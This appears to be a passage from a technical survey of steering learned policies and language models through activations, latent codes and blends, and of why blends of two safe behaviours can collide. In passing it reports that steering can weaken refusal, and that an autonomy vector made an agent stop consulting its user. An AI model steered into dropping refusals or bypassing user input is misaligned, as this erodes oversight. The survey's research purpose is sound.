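The usual method starts with examples of two contrasting behaviours, A and B. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, and calculate an average for each set, μ_A and μ_B. The difference between the averages is the direction from A to B. When the model later runs on a new input, they add a multiple α of this difference to its activations h:

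h′ = h + α(μ_B − μ_A)

Suppose the activations for walking average (2, 1) and those for sprinting average (6, 4), so the difference is (4, 3). We add α times this difference to the walking average. Setting α = 0.5 gives the midpoint, (4, 2.5), and α = 1 gives the sprinting average. Setting α = 2 extrapolates beyond sprinting to (10, 7), and a negative α moves away from sprinting.

α therefore works like the dial λ when starting from an average, but the match is looser in practice. An individual activation of (2, 3) goes to (6, 6) at α = 1, because it keeps its offset from the average. If the model is already sprinting, any positive α is extrapolation. Many researchers rescale the direction, for instance to length 1, so an α of 3 can be a much larger change in one experiment than in another.

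Even if two averages are typical activations, the points between them may not be. Suppose jogging activations average (2, 4). The route from walking to jogging to sprinting then bends at jogging, and the midpoint of the straight line from walking to sprinting, (4, 2.5), is 2.5 units from all three averages. Perhaps no gait produces activations near that point, in which case the later layers have never processed any like it. Clusters of latent codes can have the same kind of gap between them.

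A curved path through (2, 4) would avoid the gap, but the two averages don't determine where the curve should go, so finding it would require examples of jogging. The graph of related emotions that Murthy and colleagues used for pictures of faces is a path of this kind.

### Finding the controls in a motor policy

An early demonstration came from Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*. They took trained motor policies and looked for single units, the network's individual computing elements, that could serve as controls. Their inspiration was neuroscience, where electrical stimulation of different parts of a monkey's motor cortex evokes different movements. The method has five steps:

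1. Run the policy for five episodes, recording the activation of every unit and quantities such as the body's speed and turning rate.
2. Cut each recording into short, overlapping windows and calculate how strongly each frequency appears in each window.
3. For each quantity, choose the unit whose pattern of frequencies is most similar.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to decide whether to raise or lower the unit.
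5. To evoke a movement, hold the unit at a fixed value while the rest of the network runs as usual.

Step 4 uses the phase difference p, which measures how far one cycle lags behind the other:

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

If the signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1. The unit's fixed value is cρ, where c sets the strength.

Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, was trained only to move forward, but people could make it crouch, jump, walk on tiptoe and do a backflip by holding units at chosen values. For the backflip, they activated the units for height, pitch and knee force together. As a side effect, the two knees could push with unequal force and make the robot roll, which a person had to notice and correct by also activating the unit for roll.

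Li and colleagues also tested a driving policy trained in light traffic. In busier scenes with obstacles, it reached its destination 75% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when a person could activate its units from a keyboard. People who took over the steering and throttle got it there 92% of the time, but they gave input for about 31 time steps per episode, compared with 2.6 for those activating units. The person decided when to brake or swerve, so this is evidence that people can use the units as controls, but it is little evidence about the policy's own judgement.

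It is weaker evidence for interpolation. The researchers usually chose c by trial and error, so a user has no scale for choosing a setting. In one experiment, a feedback controller adjusted the turning unit of a four-legged robot and followed a target heading about as precisely as a controller that used the policy's normal command input. But feedback corrects errors as they arise, so it can succeed even if the relationship between the unit's value and the turning rate is irregular.

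### Steering robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers build it from a model already trained on images and text, so its activations may contain directions that correspond to words such as "slow", even though it outputs only actions.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for units whose output favours words such as "fast" or "slow" and held groups of them at fixed values. In simulation, they used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, with strengths from 2 to 20. On average, the "fast" units produced 27.7% more gripper movement than the "slow" units.

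On a real arm with a different model, the "low" units produced the lowest carrying height and the "slow" units produced the smallest movements. Both had more effect than adding the corresponding word to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" units made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast, in which case its default would be at one end of the range. The speed test measured only single decisions, not a steered run. The arm carried out only the unsteered model's actions while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done at each moment.

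Results from full runs are much less encouraging. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) held units in OpenVLA at three fixed strengths to try to raise either the gripper's height or its speed. The figures below are averages over their four sets of simulated tasks.

| Strength | Success when raising height | Mean height | Success when raising speed | Mean speed |
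|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | under 2% | 12.3 cm/s |

At the strengths where the robot still succeeded at its tasks, the intended quantity hardly changed. At strength 20, the robot failed most of its tasks, and its mean height and speed fell. These means are imperfect measures, because an arm spends much of its time low and still while grasping. A measure of speed that counts only fast movement did rise at strength 20 in all four sets of tasks. But none of the three strengths would have suited a user who wanted a somewhat faster robot.

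Babu and colleagues then replaced the fixed strength with feedback. At each step, their controller compares the current height or speed with a target and adjusts the strength between 0 and 20. This kept success at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed, but mostly by leaving the behaviour unchanged, since mean speed under feedback was 14.3 cm/s. Results were better on a second benchmark, where a learned version of the controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. That version needs separate training for every task.

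### Moving only as far as necessary

A fixed push affects every activation equally, including those that don't need it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first train a probe to predict a property of the robot's behaviour from its activations. If the prediction is outside the range the user wants, they make the smallest change that brings it to the edge of the range:

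change = (target − prediction) × W / ‖W‖²

W is the list of weights in the probe. If W is (3, 4) and the prediction has to rise by 5, the change is 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). This raises the prediction by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the prediction is already in range, the change is zero.

They compared this with rewording the instruction and with the method of Häon and colleagues. The model was π0.5. The wine-bottle task was run in simulation, and the other tasks were run on a real robot.

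| Preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Fixed units | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not plastic, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot still picked up the mug in every case, so steering changed the grasp without making it less reliable. However, the formula guarantees only the probe's prediction. The robot grasped the mug by the rim in 26% of runs even though steering had put the prediction in the right range.

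These are also choices between two options, and a grasp halfway between a mug's handle and its rim would not be useful. The height to which the arm lifts an object does have a midpoint, and there Buurmeijer and colleagues found that steering met the limits far more often than rewording did. Directly limiting the commanded movement also worked well, and that doesn't require looking inside the network. In a separate test of single outputs, as they added larger multiples of the probe's direction, the movement commands generally changed in order, but the gripper's open-or-close command was less regular.

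When the options are discrete, steering may change only how often the model picks each one. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a navigation robot that sometimes reasons before it chooses an action. An unfamiliar camera view cut the frequency of reasoning from 12% to 3%. Adding a difference of averages raised it to 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% at successive settings, while random directions left it at 3% or less. The frequency rises smoothly, but each decision either includes reasoning or doesn't, as with the coin toss between walking and sprinting.

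### Combining two tasks in one run

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tried to combine two whole tasks. The robot model π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. For each known task, Li averaged the activations at the words of the instruction over 20 demonstrations. Call these averages T₁ and T₂. During the new task, the program adds one mixture of them and subtracts the opposite mixture:

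[(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁] = (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

During the run, α rises from 0 to 1, so the program at first pushes the model towards the first task and away from the second, then gradually reverses. Halfway through, the two mixtures cancel, so the program adds nothing and the model runs on its ordinary instruction.

On 20 new combinations, success rose from 9% to 83%. The gain comes from a well-timed switch between two behaviours, so it doesn't show that the model can perform a blend held at one setting. Replacing the first task's instruction with the second's partway through was enough to raise success to 69%.

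The experiment also showed that the underlying skills were narrow. When Li moved target objects to new places, all four models failed every time. The arm went to the object's old location and picked up whatever was there. The combined behaviour joined one memorised route to another, so it depended on the objects being in their original places.

### When one direction isn't enough

Two behaviours may differ in several ways at once, and a single difference of averages can miss much of this. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared successful and failed robot runs. Instead of adding a direction, their method multiplies the activations by a gate that keeps some directions and shrinks others. For one set of runs, the factor for each direction is

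factor = variance / (variance + c)

where the variance measures how much activations differ along that direction and c is a constant. If c is 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The method builds one gate from successes and another from failures, then combines them to favour directions that are prominent only in the successes.

| Tasks for π0.5 | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | One direction | Gate |
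|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, ten long tasks | 43% | 40% | 47% | 80% |
| MetaWorld, ten tasks | 69% | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| RoboCasa, seven kitchen tasks | 40% | 31% | 42% | 55% |

The gate did much better than the single direction, which supports the idea that success involves several dimensions of the activations. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because fine-tuning had only 15 runs per task to learn from, and Miao and colleagues attribute its poor results to overfitting. For the first two benchmarks, they also chose partly trained models because fully trained ones rarely failed. The gate's own strength setting interpolates between normal and filtered activations, so it can't produce a behaviour halfway between two skills.

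### Changing a language model's character

Anthropic's persona vectors apply the difference of averages to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a written description of a trait and automatically finds the direction that separates activations with the trait from those without it. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and a negative α suppresses it. Suppression could help when fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character. Researchers can also monitor a trait without changing anything by measuring how far the activations extend along the vector.

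Experiments with other personality vectors find that steering works, but unevenly. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) steered the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and openness, in four open-weight models. The gap in trait scores between high and low steering ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 points. Fluency usually fell, and the largest drop, 1.6 points, came from making one model less open. In another model, the gap in extraversion was 3.5 points but fluency fell by no more than 0.4, so the size of the intended change doesn't determine how much fluency is lost.

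A steady change in activations can also make behaviour jump. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), models answered multiple-choice personality questions, and their answers moved from one extreme to the other in steps as α increased. When the prompt already described an extroverted character, steering had no visible effect at any setting. Steering that works with one prompt could therefore do nothing with another.

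Prompting is often the better choice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that a formal tone and bullet points were easy to steer in both models tested, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest styles. Rhyme and screenplay format need a structure that holds across many lines, which a constant push at every word might not provide.

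Some traits have little room to increase. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examined nine traits related to acting as an agent and found that both models it tested showed all nine by default. A model's normal behaviour, like that of the arm that was already "fast", isn't necessarily in the middle of the range.

### Side effects on other traits

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough measurements of selectivity. They scored 67 behaviours in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each behaviour they could steer, they found the range of α in which the text didn't break down, tried five settings within it, and had another model rate every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

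Within that range, the ratings changed roughly in proportion to α, which helps predictability. But selectivity was poor. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked, so steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Steering towards apparently harmless behaviours can also weaken safety behaviours such as refusal.

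Steering one behaviour often had a side effect on a second, while steering the second had either no effect on the first or the opposite effect. In one model, making replies more thorough also made them disclose more uncertainty, but making them disclose more uncertainty made them less thorough. To see how this can happen, suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose also that adding a vector changes A by its first number minus half its second, and B by its second number plus half its first. Steering A by 1 then raises B by 0.5, while steering B by 1 lowers A by 0.5.

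The two steering directions in this example are perpendicular, so comparing them would suggest no side effects. Ong and colleagues found that even the best measure of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the links. Their alternative method estimates how a change spreads through the later layers. In the cases it flagged, it correctly predicted whether a side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68% to 78% of the time.

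Intervening only when activations leave their usual range can limit side effects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this along the direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from other characters. Its method, activation capping, sets a minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the activations measure 7 along the direction, the program adds 3, but it does nothing if they measure 12. However, the usual range depends on the input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums calculated from English text don't transfer to other languages.

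### Interpolating sentences and weights

Some language models have a latent space because researchers built them around an autoencoder. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) interpolates between the codes for two sentences, using both pairs with similar meanings and pairs with different meanings.

Text is hard to change gradually because a sentence can't contain half of one word and half of another. Neighbouring codes can give the same sentence until the decoder suddenly changes a word, and Zhang lists only the distinct sentences along each path. The decoder can also produce fluent sentences that are false. Between the true sentences "a whale is a mammal" and "a shark is a fish", it could produce "a whale is a fish", which is grammatical and uses only words from the endpoints.

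Another option is to interpolate between two language models' weights, as Rocca and colleagues did with motor controllers. This is more likely to work when both models are fine-tuned versions of the same original. The blended weights affect the model's response to every input, whereas activation steering can be switched on for one reply and off for the next.

### From single replies to agents

Most of the language-model experiments above score single replies, but an agent's small faults can accumulate over many steps. If steering adds a 2% chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 64%.

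Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested steering on a Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B agent that could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built vectors for five traits and tried them at multiples of 1, 2 and 3. The experiment had 1,800 runs of up to five turns each.

The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. At α = 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per run, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above α = 5, the agent stopped making tool calls. The vector worked only if Yap applied it while the model processed its prompt. Applying it only while the model generated its reply had no measurable effect, so in this model a user couldn't adjust the agent's autonomy partway through a reply.

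The vector for eagerness to use tools had stranger effects. Without steering, the agent made no tool calls in 38% of runs. This rose to 58% at α = 2 and then fell to 26% at α = 3, where the agent made more than three times as many calls as usual, mostly web searches. The vector therefore made the agent less likely to use tools at α = 2, which a test of only α = 0 and α = 3 would have missed.

All five vectors also mostly controlled whether the agent acted alone or left matters to the user. Even the vector for deference made it ask fewer questions and use other tools more. A probe could read attitude to risk from the activations as accurately as it could read eagerness to use tools, but adding the risk vector only suppressed the agent's activity.

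Yap counted the agent's questions and its calls to tools that returned prepared answers. These counts don't measure whether the agent did the right thing. An agent that stops asking questions may have become better at working alone or started to guess what the user wants.

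## How can a blend of two safe behaviours be unsafe?

An agent can perform two behaviours safely and still have an accident when it performs a blend of them. Suppose a robot has learned two ways past an obstacle. One path passes 1 metre to the left of the obstacle's centre and the other passes 1 metre to the right. The obstacle extends 0.5 metres each way from its centre. If we count left as negative and average the two positions, a blend passes at

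x = (1 − λ)(−1) + λ(1) = 2λ − 1

A robot treated as a point hits the obstacle if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it collides for every λ between 0.25 and 0.75. A robot 0.6 metres wide would collide for every λ between 0.1 and 0.9, although it would still clear the obstacle by 0.2 metres at both endpoints.

The blends collide because the safe positions don't form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Under a 30 mph limit, for example, the legal speeds form a convex set, so the average of any two is also legal. The safe positions here form two separate regions with the obstacle between them, so a straight line from one region to the other crosses the obstacle. If both paths pass on the same side, say 1 metre and 2 metres to the right, every blend of them is safe.

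### Can a learned space go round the obstacle?

A policy can turn the code halfway between two others into a path that isn't the average of their paths. In *Motion Planning by Learning the Solution Manifold in Trajectory Optimization*, Osa (2021) trained networks to turn a single number into a path for a robot arm. In one task, the code −1.28 took the arm's tip behind an obstacle and 1.28 took it over the top. Codes in between produced paths that changed gradually from one to the other and stayed clear of the obstacle.

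In another task, one endpoint again went over an obstacle and the other went behind it, but some of the codes between them produced collisions. A separate program repaired the colliding paths, and the path then switched abruptly from one kind to the other somewhere between the codes −0.34 and 0. The words "over" and "behind" describe the endpoints of both tasks, so a user couldn't have told from them which task had safe codes in between.

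The two tasks differ in whether one path can change gradually into the other without touching anything. An arm's path in three dimensions can sometimes shift from over an obstacle to behind it, but a robot's path on a flat floor can't shift from one side of an obstacle to the other without going through it. If the point where the robot passes the obstacle moves continuously from −1 to 1 as λ rises, it must be 0 at some setting, however the space was learned. The robot can avoid the collision only if it stops short or if its behaviour changes abruptly as λ rises.

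A learned space can shrink the dangerous range of λ, but a smaller range is harder to find. If the robot keeps well to the left until λ = 0.49 and well to the right from λ = 0.51, at most 2% of the values of λ lead to a collision. A tester who tried only 0.4 and 0.6 would find nothing wrong.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar narrow range when they varied a vehicle's starting position instead of a dial. Their continuous policies steered the vehicle left if it started on the left of the road and right if it started on the right, so near the centre they steered it straight ahead. In simulation, the dangerous starting positions covered less than a centimetre, and tests with random starts had made the policies look safe. They then ran a continuous policy on a real mobile robot at 0.3 metres per second. The robot avoided a square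 obstacle when it started from either side but hit it when it started from a central position. With a policy that could jump between left and right, it avoided the obstacle from the sides and the centre.

Another approach is to follow a curved route through the latent space. *Reactive Motion Generation on Learned Riemannian Manifolds* (2022) calculates routes that bend away from obstacles and can combine parts of overlapping demonstrations. But if obstacles block every region that the demonstrations cover, no safe route is left. *Learning-based Collision-free Planning on Arbitrary Optimization Criteria in the Latent Space* (2022) instead trains a space in which every code is meant to give a collision-free arm posture, so that even a straight line would be safe. It still adds a separate collision check, because learning alone can't rule out collisions.

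### Collisions in policies that learn from several routes

Ordinary imitation learning can produce a dangerous average even though nobody is turning a dial. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass the obstacle at −1 and half at 1, and training penalises the squared distance from the demonstration. The average penalty for passing at x is

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1

This is lowest at x = 0, in the middle of the obstacle.

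In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way. Half of its 100 demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. Standard imitation learning pushed the object straight ahead into the obstacle and never succeeded, while a method that could commit to one side succeeded 95% of the time. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), a policy with a single output likewise averaged the valid routes and failed every attempt at four synthetic tasks. These results show failed tasks rather than injuries or damage. Pushing an object into a small obstacle may do no harm, but the same error would matter if the obstacle were somebody's hand.

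In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted collisions by a simulated walking robot that had to cross a small area full of obstacles. They compared their own method with four others that learned from the same demonstrations.

| What the policy does | Collisions, familiar numbers of obstacles | Collisions, new maps |
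|---|---|---|
| Predicts one action (two methods) | 56.0% and 70.9% | 80.0% and 84.7% |
| Picks from several possible actions (two methods) | 55.2% and 65.0% | 80.0% and 81.3% |
| Chooses a route first, then an action | 3.2% | 2.6% |

The methods in the second row can avoid averaging by picking left or right. But they can also pick left at one step and right at the next, which may be just as dangerous. The method in the third row takes its previous choice into account, which helps it stay on one route.

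Peng and colleagues say that averaging and switching fit these numbers, but acknowledge that they haven't proved what caused each collision. One of their comparisons suggests that other errors also matter. A version that chose a route first but learned its actions only from the demonstrations still collided in 25.8% of trials with familiar numbers of obstacles and 30.7% on new maps.

A policy with a single output doesn't always average the behaviours it learns from. In *FlowStride* (2026), such a policy learned from two humanoid gaits with different cadences and mostly settled on the faster one. It lost the slower gait, but it didn't create an untested gait in between.

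### Tossing a coin once per episode

The robot can combine its two paths safely by choosing one at random before it sets off and keeping to it. To see why, let the cost of an episode be a number that measures whatever we want to avoid, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Policy A has an average cost of c_A and policy B an average cost of c_B. The robot picks B with probability λ and A otherwise. After the draw, the episode is an ordinary run of one policy, so

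average cost = (1 − λ)c_A + λc_B

The mixture's average cost is a weighted average of the two policies' average costs, so it can't exceed the larger one. If both policies keep their average cost below some limit, the mixture does too. In the obstacle example, both costs are 0, so the robot doesn't collide at any λ.

Researchers use this fact in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping an average cost below a limit. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) applies the same weighted average to the states the agent visits. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves that, with one coin toss per episode, the chance of being in a given state and taking a given action at a given time is the weighted average of the chances under the two policies. The expected total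 reward or cost is therefore a weighted average too. *Double Duality* (2024), which credits such mixed policies to Altman (1999), uses them to prove that the achievable state and action probabilities form a convex set, unlike the safe positions.

The formula also gives the share of episodes in which an agent can use a riskier policy. If a safe policy has an average cost of 1, a more rewarding one has an average cost of 5 and the limit is 2, the agent can use the second policy in up to 25% of episodes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a mixture of a safe policy and an optimal one in its proofs.

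However, a limit on the average still allows dangerous episodes. In this example, one episode in four has an expected cost of 5, well over the limit. A mixture stays within the limit in every episode only if both of its policies do.

The guarantee also depends on tossing the coin only once. Suppose the robot starts in line with the obstacle and takes two sideways steps of 0.5 metres before reaching it. Policy A steps left twice and policy B steps right twice. If the robot tosses the coin again before the second step, it can step once in each direction, return to the centre and collide.

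| How the policies are combined | Sideways steps | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| One toss per episode | left-left or right-right | 0% |
| A new toss at each step | any of the four sequences | 50% |
| Average of the two actions | none | 100% |

The formula also doesn't cover averaging codes or network weights, because averaging creates a new policy whose cost isn't in the formula. It would give an upper limit on the blend's cost only if cost were a convex function of the code, with no peak between the endpoints. Cost isn't convex in the obstacle example, where it is 0 at both endpoints and 1 in the middle. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) makes the general point that an agent's expected return is neither convex nor concave in the policy itself.

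*Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes that the coin toss can be written as one ordinary policy, but the weights then have to change from state to state. Each policy's weight in a state is proportional to how often, over many coin tosses, the robot would be in that state while following that policy. At the start, the robot steps left or right with equal probability. Once it is 0.5 metres to the left, only policy A could have brought it there, so it steps left again. A fixed 50:50 blend would still give both policies equal weight there.

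As with walking and sprinting, however, a coin toss never produces anything in between.

### Blending a person's steering with a planner's

Engineers faced the obstacle problem in shared control, where a person and an automatic planner steer a machine together. In a smart wheelchair, for example, the rider and the planner each propose a velocity, and the usual method, linear blending, averages them:

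command = K × rider's command + (1 − K) × planner's command

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose the rider heads left of an obstacle and the planner's best path is to the right. If K is near 0.5, the wheelchair drives into the obstacle. If K is near 0, the planner overrides the rider's safe choice, and if K is near 1, the rider gets hardly any help.

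Trautman also proves that linear blending is generally suboptimal when the rider or the planner has more than one reasonable option. The proof concerns a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the rider, so it doesn't imply a collision in any particular case. When the two commands are close, linear blending can be the best choice. But Trautman (2016) warns in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will be catastrophic.

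Trautman's alternative keeps several of the planner's paths and picks one that is both good and close to what the rider wants. In a simplified version, the score of each path is

score = planner's rating × exp(−distance² / 2γ)

where the distance is between the planner's path and the rider's, and γ sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. Suppose γ is 1, the planner rates the right-hand path 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, and the rider wants the left-hand one. The right-hand path is 2 metres from the rider's, so it scores 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.08. The left-hand path scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the wheelchair goes left.

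The 2015 analysis included no experiments. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues tested both methods in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces* (2017). Ten people drove a simulated wheelchair down a narrow corridor and through a doorway. The table gives the average number of collisions.

| Input device | No help | Linear blending | Trautman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.36 |
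| Head-operated switches | 8.55 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

Linear blending greatly reduced collisions with both devices, and with the head-operated switches it did slightly better than Trautman's method. With the sip-and-puff switch, collision counts under linear blending varied so much between people (standard deviation 14.06) that the difference between the two methods is uncertain.

These results are consistent with the argument about averages, because the experiment largely avoided the situation where that argument applies. The linear blend gave the planner almost full control near obstacles, so the command there was rarely an even mixture. The planner also aimed for a point 1 metre away in the direction the person had indicated, which made it less likely to choose the opposite side. And the unaided sip-and-puff steering was not a safe endpoint, with 29 collisions per drive. *Probabilistic vs linear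 blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) reports that Trautman's approach was safer than linear blending, particularly for novice users.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, got less favourable results for blending. Ten people used virtual reality to steer a simulated robot arm to pick up three cubes in a cluttered space and put them in a basket. The system blended each person's target with an assistant's, averaging the positions and using spherical interpolation for the orientations. Without a strict safety filter, adding the assistant tended to increase collisions, though the researchers do not claim that the differences in these counts are statistically significant.

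This isn't a clean test of two safe commands either, because the assistant's targets came from simple rules based on the shapes of the objects to be grasped, and its own commands may not have avoided the clutter. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) instead designs the planner's commands so that the blend itself meets the safety requirements.

### Other causes of unsafe blends

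A blend can also fail when there is no obstacle between its endpoints. The causes of failure leave different signs, though a single accident can have more than one cause.

| Cause | What would be observed |
|---|---|
| Averaging across an unsafe region | Collisions at middle settings, which stop when the obstacle is removed |
| Code outside training coverage | Poor movement at that setting even in an empty room |
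| Abrupt switch | Each setting works when held constant, but the agent falls soon after a change |
| Unlabelled variable | The named quantity is as intended, but another one passes a safe limit |
| New situation | The same code is safe in one place and fails in another |
| Automatic planner | Failures occur mostly at codes that the planner chose and nobody had tested |

Untrained blends can fail, as many mixtures of two dances did in simulations by Rocca and colleagues. Poor training coverage could be the reason, but these experiments don't show that it was, and agents can also succeed at things they never practised. The four-legged robot in *AllGaits* (2024) walked with artificial gaits absent from its training, such as one with three legs moving together and the fourth half a cycle out of step. In *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), averaging the actions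 of two policies, one with 0.5-metre strides and one with 1-metre strides, helped a simulated biped handle rougher ground than it could without interpolation. A better test would train the same policy with and without the in-between codes and compare how often it falls.

The evidence on abrupt switches is much stronger. In *Learning Setup Policies* (2021), a simulated biped had to switch from a walking policy to a jumping policy. It succeeded 1.5% of the time when it switched directly and 82% when a third policy prepared it for the jump. These are success rates, so they don't show how many failures would have damaged a real robot. *Learning Multimodal Bipedal Locomotion and Implicit Transitions* (2023) found a similar failure between walking and launching into a leap. Each policy worked alone, but the switch put the robot in states that were absent from the launching policy's training.

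Blending can be safer than switching directly between controllers. The simulated character in *Adaptive Tracking of a Single-Rigid-Body Character in Various Environments* (2023) could switch directly without falling if the controllers' speeds were within 30% of each other or both controllers were exceptionally robust. For larger differences, such as between a fast walk at 1.8 metres per second and a run at 3.6, raising λ from 0 to 1 over one second produced smooth transitions.

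An unlabelled variable can become dangerous even if every labelled one stays between its endpoint values. Suppose a car has two safe behaviours. In one, it drives straight at 30 metres per second, and in the other, it rounds a bend of radius 20 metres at 10 metres per second. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature, where curvature is 1 divided by the radius.

| | Speed | Curvature | Sideways acceleration |
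|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 30 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway blend | 20 m/s | 0.025 per metre | 10 m/s² |
| Tight bend | 10 m/s | 0.05 per metre | 5 m/s² |

At the midpoint, the car needs more grip than ordinary tyres usually have, although its speed and the curvature of its path are both moderate. This is the same convexity problem, but without an obstacle. The example is calculated, not observed. Researchers have measured unintended changes in driving, such as the shorter following distance in MAVERIC, but these changes are not crashes.

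A code that tests as safe in one situation may be unsafe in another. The policy on Zou and colleagues' mobile robot was safe from the sides but unsafe from the centre, where it led to a real collision. Osa found that adding obstacles to a scene made some paths unusable, while others still worked. Moving from simulation to the real world also changes the situation. In *Planning in Learned Latent Action Spaces for Generalizable Legged Locomotion* (2020), a planner that chose codes for a legged robot performed worse on the real machine because some low-level controllers didn't transfer from simulation. This is evidence of worse performance, not of harm. Poor transfer may also explain why Julian and colleagues' pushing blends were unreliable.

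An automatic planner adds a further risk, because it can try far more codes than a person would and may choose ones whose predicted results are wrong, as with the unrestricted searches of Li and colleagues. *Reaching Through Latent Space* (2022) penalises improbable codes to keep the planner near familiar ones.

How often untested codes cause accidents is less clear. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid in which one policy directs a learned store of movements. The humanoid fell in 21 of 1,024 runs (2.1%) when following velocity commands and in 4.2% of runs when moving between targets. But it also had to make sharp turns and change speed, which could make it fall even with familiar codes. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record the code in use before each fall and check whether falls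 were more common with codes far from those used in training.

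## What safeguards catch a bad blend before it is carried out?

A safeguard can stop a bad blend even if nobody has tested its code. Some of the systems described so far have partial protection. BFM-Zero's training penalises some undesirable movements, and MAVERIC's conventional controllers enforce limits whatever style the passenger chooses. A separate safeguard can check the code before the policy receives it, the motion the code should produce, or the robot's state while it moves. Researchers have mostly tested these checks on ordinary commands and policies, so it is unclear whether they would detect a bad blend.

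### Checking the code

The simplest check is whether a code resembles those in the training data. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, use one for a humanoid robot that follows typed commands. A network turns each command into a list of numbers e, and the program calculates how far this is from the training commands:

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Here μ is the average training code and Σ describes how the training codes vary around it. If a code were a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. The limit on d is set so that 95% of the training commands pass. If a new command exceeds it, the robot goes to a standing pose and waits for the next command.

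The check rejected 91 of 100 commands with unfamiliar verbs, such as "levitate", and 77 of 100 extreme acrobatic ones, such as "flying tornado kick". It also rejected 3.7% of ordinary commands. A stricter limit rejected 95 of the commands with unfamiliar verbs, 93 of the acrobatic ones and 9.4% of the ordinary ones.

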